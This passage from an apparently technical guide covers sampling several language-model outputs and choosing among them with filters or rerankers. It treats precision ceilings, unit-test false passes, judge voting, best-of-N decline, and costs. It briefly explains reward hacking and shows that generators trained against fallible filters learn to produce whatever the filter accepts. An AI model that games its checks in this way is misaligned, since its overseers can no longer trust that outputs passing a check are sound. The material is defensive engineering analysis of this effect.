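Other methods change the reward. Sinha and colleagues divide each answer's reward by its frequency in the group. If six of eight samples give one correct answer and two give another, each sample of the common answer gets a reward of 1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33, and each sample of the rare one gets 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) instead train the model to spread its probability over each sampled group in proportion to a function of the rewards. On hard optimisation puzzles, this method scored 43.9% on their measure of solution quality, compared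 with 40.1% for GRPO.

During preference tuning, a developer can label equally good outputs as ties or favour unusual outputs among the good ones. A model that has lost variety may also regain some through further fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning on suitable examples could move a model's variety towards that of the examples, whether it started too low or too high.

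### What applies to facts and toxicity

The mathematics of pass/fail rewards is the same for a proof checker, a fact-checker and a toxicity classifier. But losses of coverage have been measured mostly in maths and programming, and three differences limit how far those results apply to factual accuracy and toxicity.

In mathematics, a rare sample may contain a correct derivation that the model could not produce reliably, but a rare answer to a factual question is often another guess. The Think version of Olmo 3 lost 79% of its variety on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues did not separate true from false answers on that test, so much of the lost variety may have been false answers. News summaries are closer to the mathematical case, because the article contains the facts and many different summaries are acceptable.

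Training a model so that most of its outputs are harmless usually improves coverage for toxicity, since an ordinary prompt has many harmless answers. However, the model may end up producing only a few stock replies, which pass a toxicity filter but fail a relevance check.

Finally, fact-checkers and toxicity classifiers are often wrong, whereas a proof checker almost never is. A generator trained against a fallible filter learns to produce whatever the filter accepts, including the bad outputs that the filter misses. Using the same filter again on the candidates then catches very little, so a separate filter, or people, should judge them.

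### Finding out why every candidate failed

When a filter rejects a whole candidate set, there are four likely causes, each with a different remedy:

| Cause | Example | Typical sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate candidates | Every candidate names Mercury as the hottest planet | One or two distinct answers | More variety |
| Missing knowledge | Each candidate gives a different birthday | Many distinct answers, all wrong | Retrieval |
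| Over-strict filter | The filter rejects every harmless text about gay people | People find acceptable candidates | Recalibration |
| Impossible request | The user wants the council's reasons, but the article gives none | People can't write an acceptable answer either | Abstention |

The signs in the table are only clues. A model can repeat one wrong answer because it lacks the right one, for example, in which case more variety will only produce other wrong answers. To find the cause, a builder can take about 100 prompts for which the filter rejected everything and apply four tests in order:

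1. People label the rejected candidates without seeing the filter's scores. If any candidate is acceptable, the filter was too strict.
2. For the remaining prompts, someone with access to good sources tries to write an acceptable output. If this can't be done, the request is impossible.
3. For the prompts still left, the builder draws a new set with a method that gives more variety, such as asking for a list or using a second model. If people find an acceptable output in it, the original candidates were too similar.
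4. If not, the builder adds a document with the relevant facts to the prompt and draws again. If this works, the model lacked the knowledge.

The filter is tested first because a faulty filter would spoil the later tests. People label the candidates in every test for the same reason. In the third test, new draws sometimes succeed by luck, so the builder should also draw the same number of extra candidates with the old settings. If the old settings succeed just as often, the prompts were merely hard, and a larger candidate set would work as well as a more varied one.

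Some prompts will fail all four tests even though a person can answer them. The model may be unable to use the document properly, or its training may have suppressed the kind of answer required. The quickest remedy to try is a different generator, perhaps a version of the same model from before the last training stages. If that fails and such prompts are common, retraining may be worthwhile.

If the filter is slightly too strict on everything, loosening its threshold fixes the problem. But if it rejects nearly all harmless texts about one subject, loosening the threshold for every prompt would admit many bad outputs on other subjects, so the builder should retrain the filter with examples from that subject or set a separate threshold for it.

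Suppose the tests show that 40 of the 100 prompts failed because of the filter, 30 because of missing knowledge, 20 because the request was impossible and 10 because the candidates were near-duplicates. More variety would then fix at most a tenth of the failures, and the builder should start with the filter.

### Fallbacks and abstention

People can't diagnose each failure in the finished system, so it needs a fixed sequence of fallbacks. For a factual question, it might search for evidence and generate new candidates with the results in the prompt. For a toxicity failure, using a second generator is more promising. If a long answer fails because of one or two claims, the system can remove those claims or make them vaguer, then check the answer again.

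A second generator can help a great deal if it succeeds where the first one fails. With generators A and B from the beginning of this section and a perfect filter, a system could draw one candidate from B and, only if the filter rejects it, ten from A. It would succeed on 99.4% of prompts (80% + 20% × 97%) and draw an average of three candidates per prompt.

The sequence must end after a fixed number of attempts, because every new candidate is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. If a filter accepts 5% of unacceptable candidates and a request has no acceptable answer, the filter will accept at least one wrong candidate 40% of the time in ten attempts and 92% of the time in fifty.

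When all the fallbacks have failed, the system should usually abstain. The alternative is to return the best of the rejected candidates, as Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filter did. As with a toxicity threshold, the choice depends on how the harm of a bad output compares with the benefit of a good one. If a bad output does four times as much harm as a good one does good, compared with giving no answer, the system should return a doubtful output only if it is more than 80% likely to be acceptable. A medical service would give much more weight to the harm of a bad output, while a tool that suggests headlines to an editor could give it less.

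An abstention is more useful if it shows the user what to do next. A user who reads "No reliable source was found for this date" knows to supply one, which isn't clear from "I can't help with that". If the generator writes the explanation, it may invent a reason, so the explanation has to pass the filter too. The system can avoid this problem by using a fixed message for each kind of failure it can detect.

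The builder should also record how often the system abstains on each subject and for each group of users, since a low overall rate can hide a subject on which it almost never answers.

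## Choosing among candidates when the filter makes mistakes

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that the set contains an acceptable output, but the filter's error rates limit how often the system returns one.

### The precision ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for a system that draws N candidates, returns one at random from those the filter accepts, and abstains if it accepts none. For a given prompt, the formula needs three numbers:

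- *p*, the probability that a candidate is acceptable
- τ, the true acceptance rate, which is the share of acceptable candidates that the filter accepts
- *f*, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of unacceptable candidates that the filter accepts

A candidate is acceptable and passes the filter with probability *a* = τ*p*. A candidate of either kind passes with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the candidates are independent, the filter rejects all N with probability (1 − *s*)^N, and the probability of returning an acceptable output is

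S_N = (*a* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted candidates that are truly acceptable, and the second is the probability that the filter accepts at least one candidate. The first factor doesn't depend on N. If the filter checks the candidates in random order and the system returns the first one that passes, that candidate is acceptable with probability *a* ÷ *s*, however many the filter has already rejected. This share is the *precision ceiling*, and S_N can never exceed it.

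Suppose 20% of candidates are acceptable, and the filter accepts 90% of the acceptable ones and 10% of the others. Then *a* = 0.18, *s* = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26, and the ceiling is 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 69%.

| Candidates | Coverage | Returns an acceptable output | Returns an unacceptable output | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 24% | 22% |
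| 10 | 89% | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% | 31% | below 1% |

As N grows, the system abstains less often, so the chance that it returns an unacceptable output rises from 8% to 31%. Among the outputs it does return, 31% are unacceptable at every N. Whether a larger N is better therefore depends on how much harm an unacceptable output does compared with no output.

The same filter does much worse on harder prompts. If only 2% of candidates are acceptable, at most 15.5% of returned outputs would be acceptable (0.018 ÷ 0.116), even though a hundred candidates would contain an acceptable one 87% of the time.

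The ceiling is easier to plan with when written as odds:

odds that an accepted candidate is acceptable = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) × (τ ÷ *f*)

The filter multiplies the generator's odds of producing an acceptable candidate by τ ÷ *f*. In the first example that is 9, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. For 95% of returned outputs to be acceptable, the odds must be 19 to 1, so τ ÷ *f* must be 76. With τ at 0.9, the filter can then accept only about 1.2% of bad candidates, or 0.1% on the harder prompts. Lowering *f* usually helps more than raising τ. Halving *f* to 0.05 lifts the ceiling from 69% to 82%, while raising τ to 1, so that the filter never rejects an acceptable candidate, lifts it only to 71%.

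The ceiling hardly matters when there are few candidates and the false-acceptance rate *f* is low. Iyengar proves that false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N × *f*, so with 20 candidates, a filter that accepts one bad candidate in a thousand lowers it by at most two percentage points.

The formula assumes independent candidates, so near-duplicates can make it inaccurate, especially at large N. It also describes only one prompt at a time, so to apply it to a whole system, a builder has to average it over prompts, which can differ in τ and *f* as well as *p*.

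### Unit tests and the cost of errors

An additional candidate matters only if the filter has rejected all the earlier ones. In the first example, it then yields an acceptable output with probability 0.18 and a bad one with probability 0.08, whether it is the second candidate or the two-hundredth. Ignoring compute, every candidate is worth drawing if a bad output does less than 2.25 times as much harm as a good one does good, and otherwise none is. On the harder prompts, the limit is about 0.18 times. In practice, a prompt's difficulty isn't known in advance, but each rejection makes it more likely that the prompt is hard, so at some point it is better to stop.

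Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this with short Python exercises. Their filter was the set of *unit tests* supplied with each exercise, which run a program on a few inputs and compare its results with the expected ones. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which programs were really correct. In one exercise, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program turned decimals into whole numbers and still passed the supplied tests, because they contained only whole numbers.

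Programs that passed the supplied tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. Several of these models could not have matched GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited attempts, because their precision ceiling was below it. Most of the effect came from exercises with poor tests. The wrong programs that passed also followed naming and commenting instructions less well than the correct ones, so a wrong candidate that passes one check may have other faults too.

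Stroebl and colleagues then gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a cost. They illustrate the result with a simple model, using values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of exercises are easy, with 87% of attempts correct, and 42% are hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These values give the following probabilities for each attempt:

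| Attempt | System needs this attempt | It returns a correct program | It returns a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

After one rejection, the chance that the exercise is hard rises from 42% to 83%. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt still brings a small gain but the third brings a loss, so two attempts are best. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best. If it is ten times the benefit, the system shouldn't attempt the exercise at all.

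The full experiment showed the same pattern. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was low, the best number was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family, because their share of wrong programs rose slowly with more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

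Iyengar reports that wrong programs from stronger models are more likely to pass unit tests. The share that pass, *f*, rose from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the other paper's finding, because the two papers measure different things. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, so a larger share of them pass, but it makes far fewer mistakes. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then 1.35% of the weak model's programs are wrong but pass, compared with 10% that are correct, so about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. For the strong model, the figures are 3.1% and 90%, so only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

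### From code to text

The ceiling applies to any filter that sometimes accepts bad candidates, whether it checks programs or prose. The best number of candidates doesn't carry over from programs to prose, because it depends on *p*, τ, *f* and the penalty for an error. The unit tests never rejected a correct program, while filters for factual accuracy and toxicity reject many acceptable texts. However, text classifiers have an adjustable threshold, which is an advantage over a fixed set of tests.

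For toxicity, the ceiling is usually high because most candidates are harmless before filtering. In the earlier example of a toxicity threshold, 6% of candidates were toxic. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepted 98.9% of the harmless candidates and 33% of the toxic ones, which gives a ceiling of 98%. If a user is trying to provoke the system and 60% of candidates are toxic, the ceiling falls to 67% with the same error rates. Lowering the threshold to 0.05, where the classifier accepts 89% of harmless candidates and 5% of toxic ones, raises the ceiling to 92%.

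Factual questions can be much harder, since a model that lacks a fact may be right only 2% of the time. The filter also tends to make its worst errors on these questions, because a fact that is rare in the training data is often hard to find by searching too.

Outside programming, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied mathematical solutions in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*. They had people check the solutions step by step, looking for those with a correct final answer but faulty reasoning. A filter that only compares final answers accepts all of these. As the number of samples grew, both automatic and human-checked accuracy generally rose, but the gap between them remained.

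Faulty reasoning was more common on harder problems and in general-purpose models. A model specialized for mathematics with 1.5 billion parameters produced it less often than a general-purpose model with 70 billion, so the rate depends on ability at the particular task rather than on size. Language models, including GPT-4o, were poor at finding the faults. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Stroebl and colleagues tested factual claims or toxicity, so it is plausible but not established that more false or toxic texts from weaker generators pass a filter.

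### Judges that make the same mistake

A builder might try to lower *f* by asking several language models to judge each candidate and taking a majority vote. If the judges' mistakes were independent and each judge accepted 30% of bad candidates, a majority of three would accept 22% of them, and a majority of nine would accept 10%.

Real judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on Llama 3.1 70B's answers to MATH-500 (competition problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers, a third were judged correct by at least six of the eight models. For such an answer, a single judge is likely to be wrong, and a majority vote is almost certain to be.

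The effect on the ceiling depends on how the votes change both acceptance rates. If F₁ and T₁ are the false and true acceptance rates with one vote, and F_k and T_k are the rates with a majority of *k* votes, extra votes lower the precision ceiling exactly when

F_k ÷ F₁ > T_k ÷ T₁

In an example from Iyengar's proofs, 40% of candidates are acceptable. Of the bad ones, 60% are deceptive, and a judge accepts these 75% of the time and the other bad ones 5% of the time. A single vote therefore accepts 47% of bad candidates, while the majority of very many votes accepts 60%, because it accepts every deceptive one. If every judge accepts the same 90% of good candidates, the share of good candidates accepted, T, stays at 0.9 and the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. But if each judge accepts each good candidate 60% of the time, many votes raise T from 0.6 to 1, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%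 even though the filter accepts more bad candidates.

| Nine votes compared with one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.05 | × 0.75 |
| Acceptance of right answers | × 1.03 | × 1.07 |
| Questions where the ceiling fell | 61% | not reported |
| Questions where the ceiling rose | not reported | 86% |
| Change in success rate, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

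The additional votes did not help on MATH-500. They helped on GPQA, but less than predicted from the judges' average error rates. With 64 candidates, the predicted gain was 10.0 points and the actual gain was 4.8. The judges' acceptance rates varied with question difficulty, which a single average does not capture. When Iyengar instead used each pilot question's own answers and verdicts, the predicted gain was 4.6 points.

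A unanimous vote handles deceptive candidates better than a majority vote. In the example where the judges agree about good candidates, requiring three out of three votes lowers false acceptance to about 25% and raises the ceiling to 70%. But if judges often disagree about good candidates, the filter will reject many of those too. Adding a check that uses different information, such as a search for evidence, is more likely to catch a shared mistake than adding another model with similar training.

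### Why the highest score can mislead

The formulas so far describe a filter that accepts or rejects each candidate. Best-of-N instead returns the candidate with the highest reranker score, which reflects both quality and error. With more candidates, a bad one is more likely to win because of a large error in its favour.

Suppose the reranker gives three scores. Half of the candidates score low, and 10% of these are acceptable. Another 45% score high, and 80% of these are acceptable. The remaining 5% score very high, but only 40% of them are acceptable, because the reranker overrates texts full of precise, invented details. Best-of-N returns a very high scorer whenever the set contains one:

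| Candidates | Winner has a very high score | Winner is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 43% |
| 5 | 23% | 69% |
| 10 | 40% | 64% |
| 20 | 64% | 54% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |

At first, adding candidates helps the system avoid low-scoring ones. Beyond about five, it mostly makes the system more likely to select an overrated one, and with 100 candidates the result is worse than with a single draw. If the filter accepted both upper groups, the success rate would never exceed 76% or fall below its single-draw level. Iyengar proves that, in general, best-of-N's success rate approaches the filter's precision at the very top of its score range as N grows. That precision can be higher or lower than the filter's average precision.

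Researchers call this decline *reward over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*. The usual reference is Gao, Schulman and Hilton's 2022 study of how optimising a learned reward can lower true performance. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a recent example in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They sampled 512 answers to each of 1,319 school maths problems from three small models and ranked them with an older reward model. As N grew, the top-ranked answer's average score rose steadily while accuracy peaked and then fell, so the score alone would not have revealed the decline.

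The decline doesn't happen with every reranker. On MATH-500, selecting by a combined score from many weak checkers gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% for selection by the judges. On GPQA, the same score gave only about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge's vote.

### The dispute over best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-N is not optimal in general. They assume that the reranker's squared error is small on average over the generator's ordinary outputs, and they measure success by average true quality. Under these assumptions, even with a well-chosen N, best-of-N falls short of what is achievable, and a large N leads to over-optimisation. Sriraman and Block (2026) summarise this argument and then partly dispute it in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*.

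The result also depends on *coverage*, which in that paper means how closely the generator matches an ideal model. For example, the ideal model might return only outputs from a group that the generator produces 5% of the time, keeping their relative proportions the same. It would then produce each of those outputs 20 times as often as the generator does. A larger factor makes it harder for any selection rule to match the ideal model.

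Huang and colleagues propose a *pessimistic* rule that penalises large departures from what the generator normally writes. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, describe this rule as choosing a candidate at random with a probability that grows in proportion to its score. A more optimistic rule, *soft best-of-N*, lets the probability grow exponentially and becomes best-of-N in the limit. Hsu and colleagues connect the two with a setting α, which gives a candidate with score *r* the weight

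weight = (1 + (α − 1) × *r* ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (α − 1))

where λ controls how strongly scores count. With λ = 0.1, a candidate that scores 1.0 is about 148 times as likely to win as one that scores 0.5 when α is close to 1, but only 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times at α = 2, the pessimistic rule. The less the weights differ, the less harm an overrated candidate can do, and the less the system gains when the score is right.

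Sriraman and Block object to both assumptions. People usually train reward models on comparisons between two outputs, not on numerical quality, and evaluate systems in the same way. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the returned output beats an ordinary output from the generator. They measure the reranker's error ε by how often it gets a comparison between two random outputs wrong. The gap in win rate between best-of-N and an ideal model then has an upper bound made up of two terms:

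- over-optimisation, which grows roughly in proportion to N × ε
- the loss from not finding good enough outputs, which shrinks as N grows

The first term grows with N because best-of-N can return any given output up to N times as often as the generator does. If the reranker badly overrates 1% of the generator's outputs, those outputs can make up to 10% of what best-of-10 returns and up to 63% of what best-of-100 returns. When N is set to its best value, no rule that uses only samples and scores can guarantee a much better win rate than best-of-N.

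The builder still has to choose that N, so Sriraman and Block suggest a safer version that draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N ÷ M, for a fixed M. In the example with three scores, setting M = 5 makes this the same as ordinary best-of-five when N = 5, and the success rate is 69%. As N grows, the system picks from the top fifth, and the success rate approaches 70% instead of falling to 40%. The builder still has to choose M well. The success rate approaches 76% with M = 2, but only 40% with M = 20, because the top group then consists only of overrated candidates.

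The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Sriraman and Block point out that when an output is simply right or wrong, Huang and colleagues' own analysis also finds best-of-N optimal for a well-chosen N. This applies to a builder who only needs an acceptable output. The argument for a pessimistic rule is stronger when the main worry is rare but severe errors. Average harm is then a better measure than win rate, because a win rate only counts each comparison as won or lost. A losing answer that recommends a dangerous dose counts the same as one that is slightly clumsy.

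Hsu and colleagues make the choice separately for each prompt, according to how many candidates score close to the maximum. If hardly any do, a very good candidate is rare, and an optimistic rule is more likely to return it. If many do, there is little to gain from chasing the last bit of score, and the errors among the top scorers matter more. Best-of-Tails, their method, estimates this from the top K scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

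κ = average over the top K of ln((1 − next score below them) ÷ (1 − candidate's score))

α = 1 + κ ÷ (κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is a fixed reference value. If the top two candidates score 0.9 and 0.8 and the third scores 0.6, κ is the average of ln 4 and ln 2, or 1.04. If the top three scores are 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40, κ is only 0.06. With κ₀ = 0.5, the first prompt gets an α of 1.68, close to the pessimistic rule, and the second gets 1.11, close to soft best-of-N.

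Hsu and colleagues tested this on maths, multiple-choice and chat prompts, with four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates on the first two. Best-of-N often declined at large N, and the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true quality than the pessimistic rule without best-of-N's decline. But the estimate of κ is unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and many filtering systems draw only ten or so. A rare, very high score may also belong to either an excellent candidate or a convincing fabrication, and a builder needs labelled examples to find out which is more common.

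### Choosing N from existing records

For a system that already returns single outputs and records whether users found them acceptable, Schweisthal and colleagues show how to estimate what best-of-N would have achieved. The reranker scores each recorded output, along with some new samples for the same prompt. If the output scores higher than a share F of the samples, and there are no ties, best-of-N would return it

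N × F^(N − 1)

times as often as the generator does. With N = 10, an output that beats 90% of the samples gets a weight of 10 × 0.9^9, or 3.9, and one that beats half of them gets 0.02. The weighted average of the recorded outcomes estimates best-of-ten's success rate. The method doesn't need the generator's probabilities, so it works with a commercial model.

At large N, a few outputs carry nearly all the weight, which makes the estimate noisy. Schweisthal and colleagues reduce the noise with a second model that predicts outcomes, and they use the weighted records to correct its errors. In a simulation with deliberately poor predictions, the predictions alone were off by 0.37 at N = 256, while the corrected estimate was off by 0.003.

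The simplest way to choose N is to pick the value with the highest estimated success rate, but that value may come out highest by chance. A more cautious rule calculates, for each N, a lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw, adjusting for the number of values tried. It chooses the N with the highest bound, or N = 1 if no bound is above zero. In a test with a fairly strong generator and a weak reward model, always drawing 256 candidates was often worse than drawing one. The cautious rule made fewer harmful choices than picking the highest estimate.

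### Threshold or ranking

A threshold lets the system abstain, while a ranking alone always returns something, even when every candidate is bad. Requirements such as the absence of threats therefore call for a threshold. Preferences such as style or detail are better suited to ranking, which can then choose among the candidates that pass, as in Google's LaMDA chatbot.

Some scores can't support a threshold without further work. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the usual reward model learns from pairs of outputs, and that the probability of preferring one output depends only on the difference between their scores:

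P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 73%, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Because both outputs answer the same prompt, the training data don't fix the overall level of the scores for that prompt. A score of 2 might mean "excellent" for one prompt and "the least bad" for another. Before setting a threshold on these scores, a builder needs labelled candidates from many prompts to check that the same score means roughly the same thing across prompts.

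The best threshold also depends on the number of candidates. Iyengar shows this with an agent that repairs real software and a language model that estimates whether each repair is correct. With one attempt, the agent solved 32.5% of the problems. Rejecting repairs with an estimate below 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the filter rejected correct repairs and the system had no others to return. Iyengar's planning method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. These figures count an abstention as a failure, so a builder who considers a wrong repair worse than none might want the filter even with one candidate.

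With two or more attempts, returning the highest-scoring repair beat every threshold tested, the opposite of the GPQA result. To choose a rule for a particular application, the builder can run a pilot on labelled candidates, applying each rule to the same set and comparing how often it returns acceptable outputs, returns unacceptable ones and abstains.

A new pilot is needed whenever the generator changes. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models let through more wrong answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8B version. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did, no more than expected by chance. The reward models had mostly given the larger model's answers higher scores overall, and resetting the thresholds corrected for that.

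### Audit filters

A filter can't measure its own false acceptances, because it has classified every returned output as acceptable. The builder therefore needs an *audit filter*, a second check that isn't used for selection. It should differ from the first filter in training data or method. For example, if the first filter compares candidates with one another, the audit filter could search for evidence. If the selection score keeps rising with the number of candidates while the audit result levels off or falls, the system is drawing too many candidates or selecting too aggressively.

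The audit filter may miss some of the same errors as the first filter, so people should also label a random sample of returned outputs. If they find no errors among 300, the true error rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. The sample must come from returned outputs because texts that the filter overrates are more common among them than among candidates in general.

An audit loses its value if builders keep adjusting the system until the audit result improves, because they are then selecting for the audit filter's mistakes too. They can guard against this by reserving a fresh set of human labels for the final comparison.

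### Separate filters for separate requirements

A single score for overall quality lets a strength in one area make up for a failure in another, so a false answer may win because it is polite and well written. With a separate filter for each requirement, a candidate has to pass every filter, and the builder can see which one is letting errors through.

Take the earlier example in which half of the candidates are factual, 90% are non-toxic and the two properties are independent, so that 45% are acceptable. Suppose the factuality filter accepts 90% of factual candidates and 20% of false ones, and the toxicity filter accepts 97% of non-toxic candidates and 15% of toxic ones. If the filters' mistakes are independent too, this is what passes both:

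| Kind of candidate | Share of all candidates | Passes both filters | Share of accepted candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual and non-toxic | 45% | 87.3% | 80.4% |
| False but non-toxic | 45% | 19.4% | 17.9% |
| Factual but toxic | 5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
| False and toxic | 5% | 3.0% | 0.3% |

For most errors, only one of the two filters offers protection. The toxicity filter correctly accepts a false but polite answer, so only the factuality filter can catch it. The precision ceiling is 80%, and more than 90% of the bad outputs that pass both filters are false but not toxic. Halving the factuality filter's false acceptance rate would raise the ceiling to 88%, while halving the toxicity filter's would raise it only to 81%.

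## What the method costs and how to lower the cost

A system that draws N candidates for a prompt and runs a filter on each of them has a cost of

cost per prompt = N × (cost of one generation + cost of one filter call)

If filtering a candidate takes a tenth of the compute needed to generate it, 16 candidates take 16 × 1.1, or 17.6 times the compute of one unfiltered output. A builder also has to plan for latency (the time the user waits) and the memory that unfinished candidates take up.

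### What a filter call costs

The real ratio can be far from a tenth. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, a 2026 paper on guiding generation with a second model, uses a common estimate:

compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

By this estimate, a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 5% as much compute to read a text as a 32-billion-parameter generator needs to write it. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, measured models of these sizes on competition maths problems. Scoring 32 candidates added only 2% to the compute, partly because the classifier did not read the long reasoning before each solution. A verifier that wrote out its own reasoning about each candidate used over 50% more compute than the generator did.

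Checking facts by searching can take much more time and computation. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) describe a standard fact-checker that takes about 100 seconds and makes about 60 calls for a typical answer: 14 to extract claims, 23 to a search engine and 23 to judge the claims. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, which made the whole check 6.6 times as fast. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the slower checker's.

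Even with the faster version, checking a 300-token answer takes about 17 times as much compute as generating it, if the checker and the generator are the same size. The checker reads about 4,500 tokens of evidence and writes almost 300 tokens of verdicts.

| Filter | Cost of a call, in generations | Cost of 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.02 | 16.3 |
| Example above | 0.1 | 17.6 |
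| Verifier that writes out its reasoning | 1.55 | 40.8 |
| One-pass fact-checker, same size as the generator | 17 | 288 |

Checking takes less time than these ratios imply, because a model can process many input tokens at once but has to generate output tokens one after another.

Latency grows more slowly than compute if the system generates its candidates in parallel, because the user waits only for the slowest candidate and the filter. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives three reasons why a larger batch still takes longer: some candidates may have to queue, the longest of many texts is usually longer than the longest of a few, and each step slows down when the server handles more texts at once.

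Memory limits how many candidates a model can generate in parallel, because the model stores intermediate results for every token of every unfinished candidate. In tests by Sun, Haider and colleagues (*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, 2024), 120 candidates from models with seven or eight billion parameters filled an 80-gigabyte H100 GPU. Generating 480 took either four GPUs or four times as long.

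### Drawing until something passes

A system that needs only one output can stop as soon as the filter accepts a candidate. The filter in the earlier example, with a precision ceiling of 69%, accepted 26% of candidates. With that filter, the system would generate about 3.8 candidates on average (1 ÷ 0.26) instead of a fixed 20. Stopping early doesn't change the precision ceiling.

The price is waiting. If a draw takes five seconds, the average wait rises from about 5 seconds to 19, and one prompt in eleven needs more than eight draws, or 40 seconds. Drawing in small batches is a good compromise:

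| Candidates per batch | Average candidates drawn | Average batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 1.0 |

Batches of four use less than a third of the compute of a fixed 20, and 70% of users wait for only one batch.

This rule automatically uses more compute on hard prompts, including those that have no acceptable answer. Suppose the generator can't answer one prompt in ten, and the filter accepts 10% of bad candidates. With a limit of 20 draws, these prompts take 8.8 draws each on average and use a fifth of the compute, which is another reason to set a low limit.

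### Stopping rules for rerankers

A reranker has no fixed pass mark, so the system has to decide whether the best candidate so far is good enough. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat this as the *Pandora's box* problem, in which each box costs something to open and contains a random reward. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best rule is to stop at the first reward of at least τ, where

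average of max(0, reward − τ) = cost of one more draw

If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a draw costs 0.005, τ is 0.9 and the system needs ten draws on average. If a draw costs 0.02, τ falls to 0.8 and the system needs five draws on average.

In practice, the distribution is unknown and differs between prompts. Kalayci and colleagues therefore re-estimate τ after each draw. They deliberately make the early estimates a little too high so that the system doesn't stop too early. On two sets of chat prompts, their method matched the average reward of a fixed best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations.

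Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches, since waiting for one draw after another is impractical for a live service. After the first batch, the system estimates *u*, the share of ordinary outputs that its best candidate would beat. The expected gain in this share from *n* more candidates is

gain = *n* ÷ (*n* + 1) − *u* + *u*^(*n*+1) ÷ (*n* + 1)

The gain from ten more candidates is 0.038 if *u* is 0.90 but only 0.002 if *u* is 0.98. The system draws a second batch only if the gain is worth the compute and the wait. It predicts the wait from the time the first batch took, so it stops earlier when the server is busy.

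In simulations that ignored waiting time, this method matched best-of-40 with 10% fewer generations. Generating one output at a time with full knowledge of the rewards could have saved almost 49%. When waiting time was counted, the method reduced the combined total of generation and waiting by 0% to 28%. The reduction was largest when batch time grew in proportion to batch size and server speed varied a lot.

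Savings also depend on the generator. On school maths problems, *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports using 29.7% fewer samples than a fixed 16 per problem with Phi-3-medium, but only 14.4% fewer with the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rules of this kind save a useful but moderate amount, while a simple pass/fail filter can save much more when acceptable candidates are common.

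### Scoring a whole lattice at once

A lattice makes it cheaper to generate thousands of candidates, but checking each text separately loses that advantage. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *EEL*, score the shared words only once:

1. They train a *token-factored* reranker, whose score for a text is the average of one number per token. Each number depends only on the prompt, the token and the tokens before it.
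2. The system puts every token of the lattice into the reranker's input once, along with its position in the text.
3. An *attention mask* controls which other tokens the reranker can use when it scores a token. It hides words that belong only to alternative texts. If several paths lead to a token, the mask keeps one of them, chosen at random.
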